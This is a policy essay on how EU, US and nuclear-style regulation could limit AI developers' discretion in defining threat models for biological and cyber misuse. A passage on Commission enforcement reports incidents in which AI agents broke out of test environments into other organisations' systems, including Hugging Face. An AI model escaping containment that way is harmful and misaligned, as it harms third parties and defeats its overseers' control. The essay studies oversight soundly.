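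An evaluator with expertise in biological weapons may still notice that a threat model leaves out trained biologists, and would probably ask about them at the first meeting. The Code also requires some open-ended testing, which could show that the model is good at tasks only a specialist would attempt. But the developer doesn't have to take the evaluator's advice. It must describe in its Model Report whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to proceed, and it could truthfully write that it rejected their recommendation to test with biologists.

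Evaluators have more freedom after release. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including the one with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator could then bring in trained biologists without waiting for the developer to write a scenario that includes them. The developer normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, and it can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. This is an outsider's best chance under the Code to expose a narrow threat model, but it comes after the model is on sale, and the developer selects the evaluators under its own published criteria.

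### What the Commission can do about a narrow threat model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to overrule a developer. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

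The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million. Because the Code is voluntary, the fine would be for breaching the AI Act, so the Commission would have to argue that a developer that ignored biologists had failed to assess the risk as Article 55 requires.

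The European Commission would probably begin its assessment by asking the developer questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

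Such an evaluation could settle part of the dispute. The Office might ask trained biologists to use the model and find that it triples their chance of success, although any safe test would have to use a harmless substitute for the weapon. But no laboratory test could show how many biologists want to build the weapon, so the developer could accept every result and still defend its release by assuming that few do.

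The Office's own expertise will also matter. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so they may be better placed to notice that a cyber threat model omits intelligence services than to notice a gap in a biological one. The Office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser, and tools for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An employee who knew that a company had deliberately dropped biologists from its list could use the whistleblower tool to tell the Office what the Model Report left out.

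### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported on them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

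Reports also differ on which companies had to answer which questions. Borak wrote that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests, and the more than 30 companies were those that hadn't published summaries of their training data. If that is right, much of this first round concerned copyright, and fewer developers had to explain how they deal with dangerous misuse.

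The safety questions did cover some of the checks on a threat model, including independent evaluations and monitoring after release. According to the consultancy Nemko Digital, the Commission also asked what access developers had given evaluators and how they had responded to evaluators' safety recommendations. The answer to that last question could show that a developer had ignored advice to test with biologists. None of these accounts mentions risk scenarios or limits on acceptable risk. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, and those questions may have covered both topics.

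Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier then took a firmer tone, saying on 11 September that developers should "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes him as adding that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. The Commission was also building secure test environments so that it wouldn't have to rely only on developers' reports, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would help when a developer's threat model is narrow, because officials could choose which attackers to imitate.

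These warnings followed several incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems, including the attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 November the Office also asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that requests for information always come first and that investigations are possible.

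The incidents are only indirectly relevant to misuse, because nobody told the agents to attack. But the Commission would face much the same difficulty with a threat model. The victim of an incident may complain or talk to a journalist, whereas a scenario missing from the model has no victim until someone carries it out, so officials are even less likely to hear of it from anyone but the developer.

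By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. In November Virkkunen still described the work as gathering information. On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Whether any vague term has become clearer

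No reported step has established how many scenarios are "appropriate", what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling, or how much risk is acceptable. Three statements by officials suggest more definite readings of the law, but none concerns the content of a threat model.

Virkkunen told four journalists that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. The Code contains that duty, with two exceptions, but a developer that hasn't signed it could argue that the Act requires only evaluations and doesn't specify who performs them. If the Commission formally adopted her reading, such a developer would have to bring in outsiders or explain why not. But a remark to journalists isn't formal guidance, and she may have been summarising the Code.

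Virkkunen has also spoken of guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Code already gives 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If the Office told companies to allow 40 for biological risks, "adequate" time would be more definite and easy for an inspector to check, but a developer could still spend all 40 days testing novices.

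The third statement is about when the Act applies. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, which would exclude incidents during internal tests. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach.

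That dispute could affect who sees a threat model and when. Signatories have promised to assess a model before they release it, but if the lawyers are right, the Commission may have little power to enforce an assessment until the model goes on sale. Stan's description of the powers includes evaluating models before release, so the point is far from settled. A developer that uses a powerful model only inside the company might argue that the Office has no right to see its threat model, even though an employee working with the trained biologists could still steal the model.

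### Publication and audits in the United States

California's SB 53 relies mainly on requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can object when a company breaks its own promises. If the developer in the example had promised to test with trained biologists and then didn't, anyone who learned of this could compare the promise with what the developer did. But if it had promised only to consider "relevant threat actors" and then considered novices, it could claim to have kept its word.

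A duty to follow one's own framework therefore gives a developer a reason to word it loosely. Suppose a framework promises an expert review of any model that poses "significant" biological risk. When a new model makes biologists three times as likely to succeed, the company's safety staff may think the promise applies. Its lawyers may answer that "significant" refers to the risk from novices, who are far more numerous. The company chose the word, decides what it means, and benefits from the narrower meaning. OpenAI's promise not to exceed unspecified "acceptable levels" of risk would be hard to enforce for a similar reason.

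The developer's interpretation needn't be final. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a court could take a similar approach to a company's framework. But a court may hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a promise whose meaning was uncertain. The developer could also point out that the state could have asked for clearer wording when the framework was published.

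Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual audits from 2028. How much they improve threat models will depend on whether auditors can criticise a framework's content as well as the company's record of following it. If a developer planned to assess only novices and did so, an auditor checking adherence would report no problem, while one checking adequacy would ask why the developer had not also assessed biologists.

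Even an auditor with permission to check adequacy may check only adherence, because findings about adherence are much easier to defend. Accountants can tell a company that its books are wrong because accounting standards specify how to keep them. No comparable standard specifies which attackers belong in a biological threat model. An auditor could use the developer's own document to prove that a signature was missing, but would have only personal judgement to set against the developer's specialists when arguing that the model should include biologists among the attackers. California's 2026 registry of AI auditors may help a developer find a competent auditor, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging threat models.

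The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still, because it is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with access to a company's private files could learn much more than the public does. But if the auditor objected to a threat model that covered only novices, the accord would not give any authority the power to make the company change it.

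The regimes give the same threat model quite different treatment.

| Regime | Who has to see the threat model | What they check | Who can overrule the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft | Nobody outside the company | The developer judges its own coverage | Nobody |
| The EU Code and AI Act | The AI Office, in the Model Report | Adequacy and adherence, if the Office looks | The Commission |
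| California's SB 53 | The public sees the framework, which may say little about attackers | Mainly adherence | The state, if the company breaks its promises |
| White House accord | Potentially an external auditor | Depends on the auditor's instructions | Nobody with legal power |

### When industry practice supplies the meaning

If no authority defines a term, companies may end up defining it through what they do. Suppose the ten largest developers all set up a safety committee, hire a head of risk, and publish a framework with a page on biology that discusses novices but not trained biologists. An official with 30 Model Reports to read may come to regard reports with these features as normal and others as suspicious. After a few years, a lawyer could tell a court, perhaps quoting the official, that this is what an adequate assessment looks like, even though nobody had decided that biologists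 could be left out.

The Code is open to this in at least two places. It defines best practice by what developers accept, and under Measure 8.1, on responsibility within the company, it presumes that a signatory has complied if it has the right structure for its risks. A board committee should oversee the risks, senior executives should manage them, an executive who doesn't run research or products should monitor them, and someone such as the head of internal audit should tell the board whether the company's processes are adequate.

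This presumption is reasonable because a head of risk who isn't responsible for the launch can more easily recommend delaying it. But the presumption covers only Measure 8.1 and doesn't make the threat model adequate. A company can also show an inspector an organisation chart far more easily than it can show that its committee asked about biologists, so officials who are short of time may give the chart too much weight.

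The main reply is that regulators and courts can reject the industry's interpretation, as Judge Hand did when almost no tugboat owner supplied a radio. The Commission has shown some willingness to do this. Lawyers had argued that the AI Act doesn't cover a model that escapes from testing, but a Commission official claimed that it can, and the Commission sent its questions. Some of the industry's critics also now have an official role, though only an advisory one. Uuk reports that the advisory forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, which objected to optional risk selection, as a co-chair.

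But the Commission disagreed with those lawyers about an attack that had already made the news. Hand's task was also easier because two barges had already sunk. To reject the industry's view of biological threat models, the Commission would have to notice that all ten developers had left out the same people and be confident enough to say that all ten were wrong.

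## Ways to limit discretion while the science is unsettled

A government can limit developers' discretion before the science of misuse risk is settled by specifying one part of the threat model, such as the risk, the attacker or the limit, and letting developers work out the rest. If guidance told developers to include trained biologists as attackers, for example, officials would more easily notice when a developer had left them out. Each part the government specifies takes a choice away from developers, but if it gets that part wrong, every developer that follows the guidance will too.

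### Naming the risk

Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess, so a signatory can't choose to skip biological risk. Signatories must also consider biological accidents, which NIST's general text sets aside, because Samwald and colleagues define the risk as one of enabling "attacks or accidents".

The AI Office could also cite the definition against the developer that counted only novices. The definition includes significantly lowering the barriers for "malicious actors", and doesn't limit these to unskilled ones. A trained biologist whose chance of success triples also faces a lower barrier. The developer would probably reply that the change isn't significant, since a rise from 1 in a thousand to 3 in a thousand is only 0.2 percentage points. Both descriptions of the change are accurate, so the dispute would depend on what "significantly" means.

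Appendix 1.3 lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of systemic risk, but it gives no figures for any of them. Signatories therefore still choose which scenarios and attackers to consider, and how many attackers to assume. The burden of naming the risk is small relative to the benefit. A company whose model has no plausible use in one of the four fields must still assess that risk, but it may be able to finish quickly if a simple test conclusively rules the danger out.

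### Describing the attacker

The Code is more specific about who might attempt theft. Under Measure 6.1, signatories set a "Security Goal" that lists the attackers their security must withstand. The list must include insiders and the glossary's non-state group of about ten professionals with up to €1 million, so a signatory can't plan only for unskilled attackers. A signatory could also test its security by hiring ten professionals to spend a few months trying to break in.

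Signatories still decide whether to plan for a foreign intelligence service, because the measure covers one only under "other expected threat actors" and signatories judge which actors to expect. They have less discretion over insiders, because the glossary's examples include senior managers and industrial spies. A signatory that excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, as Anthropic's standard did from May 2025, would probably have to explain how its goal met the glossary's definition.

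One likely reason the Code doesn't describe misusers in the same way is that a single description couldn't serve all four risks. "Ten hackers with €1 million" makes sense as a description for cyber offence, but a manipulation campaign may need fake accounts more than technical skill, and a loss of control may involve no attacker.

Another reason is that thieves are easier to rank than misusers. A company that can keep out ten professionals can almost certainly keep out one amateur, so the description of the stronger thief covers the weaker one. This doesn't work for misuse, because a model might help a novice a great deal but give no help to an expert who already knows everything it could explain. It might also help an expert a great deal and a novice not at all, so a developer that tests only one of them learns little about the other.

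These reasons count against a single misuse attacker, but not against a short list of two or three attackers for each risk. The list would also strengthen the Code's duty to match testers to the attackers in a scenario, because the developer would no longer choose all the attackers itself.

### An attacker set by the government

A government can limit discretion by describing the threat itself, as the United States does for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues a "design basis threat" for commercial power plants, which sets out how many attackers a plant must be able to defeat and what training, weapons and tactics they have. According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, a plant's owner writes a security plan against that threat, the NRC approves the plan, and mock attackers then test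 the guards. The owner has some choice of barriers, equipment and strategy, but must plan for the attackers the NRC describes.

The NRC wrote its first version in the late 1970s and reviews the threat twice a year. It added vehicle bombs after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear site, both in 1993. In April 2003, after the September 11 attacks, it increased the assumed number of attackers and size of the bomb. An agency can evidently update such a description without new legislation, but both revisions came after an attack. An AI equivalent based on past attacks might have omitted state-run AI agents until Anthropic reported them in November 2025.

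The nuclear industry's association put the cost of security improvements after September 2001 at more than $1.2 billion, or about $18 million for each of the 65 sites. The revised threat accounts for only part of this, because the NRC had also issued other security orders.

The companies also had a say in the description. The NRC's threat staff proposed a list of weapons and then discussed a draft with the industry, which objected that some were too expensive to defend against or were the government's responsibility. The staff dropped several of them. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of the intelligence and to judgements about which defences were reasonable. GAO concluded that the process had "created the appearance" that the threat was based on what the industry thought it feasible to defend against.

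The NRC's commissioners then left out two weapons that the staff thought attackers could plausibly use. They considered what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat, but set no explicit criteria for "reasonable". Officials told GAO that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. The vague term now left discretion to the regulator instead of the companies, and the regulator defended that discretion much as a company might.

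The Government Accountability Office (GAO) called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) process generally logical and found that the number of attackers it assumed roughly matched its staff's advice. But GAO also found the NRC's requirements generally less rigorous than those the Energy Department set for its own facilities. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a nonprofit, went further than GAO. She told a House subcommittee that GAO's report was "shocking" and that it detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence" on the NRC.

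Even so, a public agency left evidence that let GAO compare the staff's first list with the final one and ask about each missing weapon. If an AI developer's specialists propose including trained biologists in a threat model and its managers remove them, an outsider can compare the two versions only if the company kept both and agrees to show them.

GAO recommended that the NRC's commissioners adopt explicit criteria for changing the threat that plants must guard against. According to a later status page for GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants*, the NRC's threat staff now give senior managers their own initial assessment before collecting industry feedback. AI officials could copy this order by writing down what attackers can plausibly do before deciding which attackers a company must guard against. If they then excluded trained biologists because the safeguards would be too expensive, the exclusion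 and its reason would at least be on record.

The comparison with nuclear plants is weakest for the most capable attackers. Since 1967, NRC rules have not required plants to defend themselves against an "enemy of the United States", a provision prompted by concern about Cuba. The government takes responsibility for that threat. If officials similarly excused AI developers from considering foreign intelligence services, it's unclear who would take responsibility for defending against them, because the developer controls access to the model.

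Secrecy is another drawback. The NRC doesn't publish the details of its threat because they could help an attacker, and GAO found that this made it difficult to ease public concern about security. But disclosure can make test results misleading. In one mock attack that GAO observed, guards may have performed better because information about the planned scenario had leaked. An AI developer that knew exactly which attacker its examiners would imitate could likewise prepare its model for that attacker.

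### Worked guidance for each field

Officials can also describe likely attackers without requiring anyone to use the description. NIST does this in two appendices to its draft that are much more specific than Practice 1.2. Appendix D covers chemical and biological misuse and separates states from non-state actors. It then gives three profiles of non-state actors, which fit the invented example.

| NIST's illustrative profile | Counterpart in the invented example |
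|---|---|
| Organised violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to facilities | None |
| Individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a PhD | The 20 trained biologists |
| Lone actor or small group with limited expertise and resources | The 1,000 novices |

A developer that read this list would be unlikely to overlook the biologists. It might also notice that even the wider threat model, which covers both biologists and novices, omits organised groups. NIST suggests comparing actors by their expertise, time, access to materials and ability to use a model, including their ability to get past its safeguards.

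A developer could still cite other parts of Appendix D to justify leaving out biologists. NIST says there that the analysis might focus in particular on less sophisticated actors, and that a model may matter less to people who are already likely to succeed. The second point wouldn't apply in the invented example, where a biologist without the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts.

NIST adds that developers mainly need detailed threat profiles when a model may advance what malicious actors can do. Otherwise, a developer can usually compare its model with existing ones instead. This saves work, but the developer needs at least a rough threat model to know which case applies.

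Appendix D also gives advice on testing. Participants should have the same level of expertise as the attackers in the profile, and analysts may look closely at the best performers as well as the average. If 50 students improve only slightly on average but two of them finish a task that nobody finished without the model, those two may matter more than the average. When tests conflict, NIST advises caution, so a developer that follows this advice can't simply report its most reassuring test.

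For cyber misuse, Appendix E suggests grouping attackers because there are too many to consider one by one. Developers can begin with state-linked hackers and criminals seeking money, then divide each group by skill and aim. NIST also mentions brokers who sell access to networks, political "hacktivists", and individuals who want to cause harm.

The appendix then shows how to estimate the harm a capability would add. A developer starts with the harm that a type of attack already causes each year and works out how the model would change it. In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes 20 per cent of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 0.8 times as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, times as many. If nothing else changes, annual harm rises by a quarter.

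NIST describes three ways a model can increase attacks. The first multiplier in the table comes from NIST's example, and the other two are invented.

| Effect of the model | What increases | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Attacks that each attacker can attempt | 1.25 |
| Attainment | The share of attempts that succeed | 1.2 |
| Accessibility | The number of attackers | 1.1 |

Multiplying the three factors gives 1.25 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.65, so the model adds 65 per cent to the existing harm. A developer that considered only automation would report an increase of 25 per cent. NIST warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be this simple. Each new target may be harder to break into than the last, or cheaper attacks may attract more criminals.

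The starting figure matters just as much. Suppose ransomware costs a region's hospitals €100 million a year in ransoms and €300 million in lost income and repairs. With the 25 per cent increase, a developer that counts only ransoms finds €25 million of added harm, while one that counts all these losses finds €100 million. NIST advises developers to consider indirect losses and the cost of defences. A developer can ignore that advice, but anyone who sees its calculation can point out that it leaves out the €300 million.

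Worked guidance therefore makes an omission harder to justify but doesn't forbid it. Specialists have to write this guidance, and it goes out of date. NIST's draft covers sexual abuse material but has no appendix for it, and NIST acknowledged in January 2025 that people hadn't agreed on the best way to model cyber misuse.

### Allowing exceptions with reasons

A more binding approach is to set a default and let developers depart from it if they explain why. NIST's suggestion that developers justify alternative practices is a mild version of this, but developers may have no reliable way to show that one safeguard works as well as another.

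The Code's firmer version for security avoids much of this problem by pairing each precaution with the objective it serves. For example, one objective is to reduce the malicious use of portable devices, and the listed precaution is a policy on removable media. A company whose computers have no usable ports might meet the objective without the policy. Measure 6.2 allows a substitute only if it achieves the same objective, and Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to justify it in its report to the AI Office.

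The Code doesn't use this approach for threat models, because Measure 2.2 has no default scenarios to depart from. For biological risk, the AI Office could create a default by recommending NIST's three non-state profiles and a state actor. A developer could still leave out trained biologists, but it would have to explain why without waiting for the Office to ask.

A developer might have a good explanation for leaving biologists out of its threat model, such as tests in which the model gave them no help. But it could also write that biologists were "not relevant to our risk profile", and if officials accepted that sentence from one company, the others would soon copy it. Defaults therefore work only if somebody rejects empty explanations. They also create some paperwork for honest developers, though a company that had already considered biologists could probably explain itself in a page.

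### Writing down the assumptions

If officials can't agree on a default, they can still ask developers to state what they assumed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes five steps for judging safeguards against misuse:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably with the attackers considered and any assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers out, and those that maintain the protection over time.
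3. Collect evidence that they work, with third parties gathering or assessing some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because attackers will find new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write a justification.

The first step replaces a rule for users with a requirement for the developer's safeguards. A usage policy might forbid people to use a model for cyberattacks. The institute would have the developer write that its safeguards *must prevent* such use, and red-team testers can then try to show that they don't. If the developer adds "by people with basic training", readers can see the limit and ask about everyone else.

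The AI Security Institute also encourages developers to share the justification with outsiders for criticism, and perhaps to publish a redacted version. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case for misuse safeguards. But the developer still chooses the attackers and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The five steps also leave out protection against theft, so a developer could follow all of them without considering that an employee might sell the model to the biologists.

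In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under it, a developer should explain which threat model each test is relevant to, and which results would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. The developer should also state what would prove its overall conclusion wrong, and whether it registered those conditions before the test.

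Most of the official guidance lets developers decide what counts as a dangerous result after they have seen the result. Registering the conditions in advance removes that choice. Suppose a developer writes in March that a score above 60 per cent would indicate a dangerous capability, and its model scores 65 per cent in April. The developer can't then pretend that it had always considered 65 per cent safe, though it can still argue that the test was too easy.

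STREAM also asks developers to report notable disagreements about what the results mean, and how long staff had to interpret them before release. Both disclosures could expose a narrow threat model. For example, readers should learn if a specialist objected that tests on novices don't support conclusions about biologists. They would also have reason to doubt that anyone had considered the objection properly if staff had two days to interpret the results.

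McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard addresses the quality of reporting, not that of the tests. The developer that counted only novices could follow the standard fully by stating that its test concerned novices. An outsider can use the standard to score a finished report, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) does with three reports from spring 2025. The developers wrote those reports before the standard existed, so a missing item wouldn't mean that a company had refused to provide it.

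Clearer reports take time, and companies often write them in a hurry before a launch. The standard's three-page template should help. Some details could also help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show these to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. The public would then depend on the body's judgement rather than on the developer's word alone.

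### Limits set by regulators

A government could also set the acceptable level of risk, which neither California's law nor the Code does. Suppose the AI Office applied the hypothetical developer's limit of 0.01 expected attacks a year to every developer. No company could then raise the limit after a bad test result, and the people exposed to the risk would have some say in it through their officials.

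The Office could also limit the combined risk from all developers. If it wanted at most 0.01 expected attacks a year from ten developers together, it could allow each of them 0.001.

But the example also shows why a limit alone isn't enough. The developer that counted only novices estimated its added risk at exactly 0.001, so it would pass even the stricter limit. A more careful developer that counted biologists and allowed for rival AI tools would report 0.005 and fail. As long as developers choose which attackers to count, a stricter limit gives them more reason to leave some out.

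Officials would also have to defend a precise number based on estimates that nobody can make precisely. This is one reason to prefer a limit on capability, which the GovAI researchers recommended to NIST. A regulator might require stronger safeguards for any model that doubles the share of people with basic training who complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks. Testers could check this without estimating the number of terrorists. Biology may be a good place to start, because McCaslin and colleagues see more agreement on capability thresholds for chemical and biological misuse than for many other subjects.

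Such a threshold has a threat model built into it. If the regulator tests only people with basic training, it leaves out skilled attackers, as the developer did, but for the whole industry. At least some companies that set their own thresholds, such as Meta and Anthropic, include skilled attackers. The regulator would need a separate test for skilled people and would have to keep both tests up to date. NIST notes that the most advanced models often match human experts on the simpler biological tasks, so a threshold based on an easy task would soon apply to every new model and no longer distinguish the dangerous ones.

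Officials could instead supply the numbers that developers are least able to estimate. NIST says in Appendix D that government agencies may be able to provide profiles of attackers and assessments of how likely they are to attempt an attack. If officials told every developer in the invented example to assume 20 biologists, no developer could pass by assuming 4. Each developer would still estimate how much its own model helps a biologist, which is something it can test and officials can check.

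The figure of 20 would also be a guess, perhaps a worse one than some companies' own guesses. If it came from secret intelligence, developers might have to use it without seeing the reasons for it. But they would all use the same figure, so officials could compare their results. If new intelligence raised the figure to 40, every developer would have to repeat its calculation.
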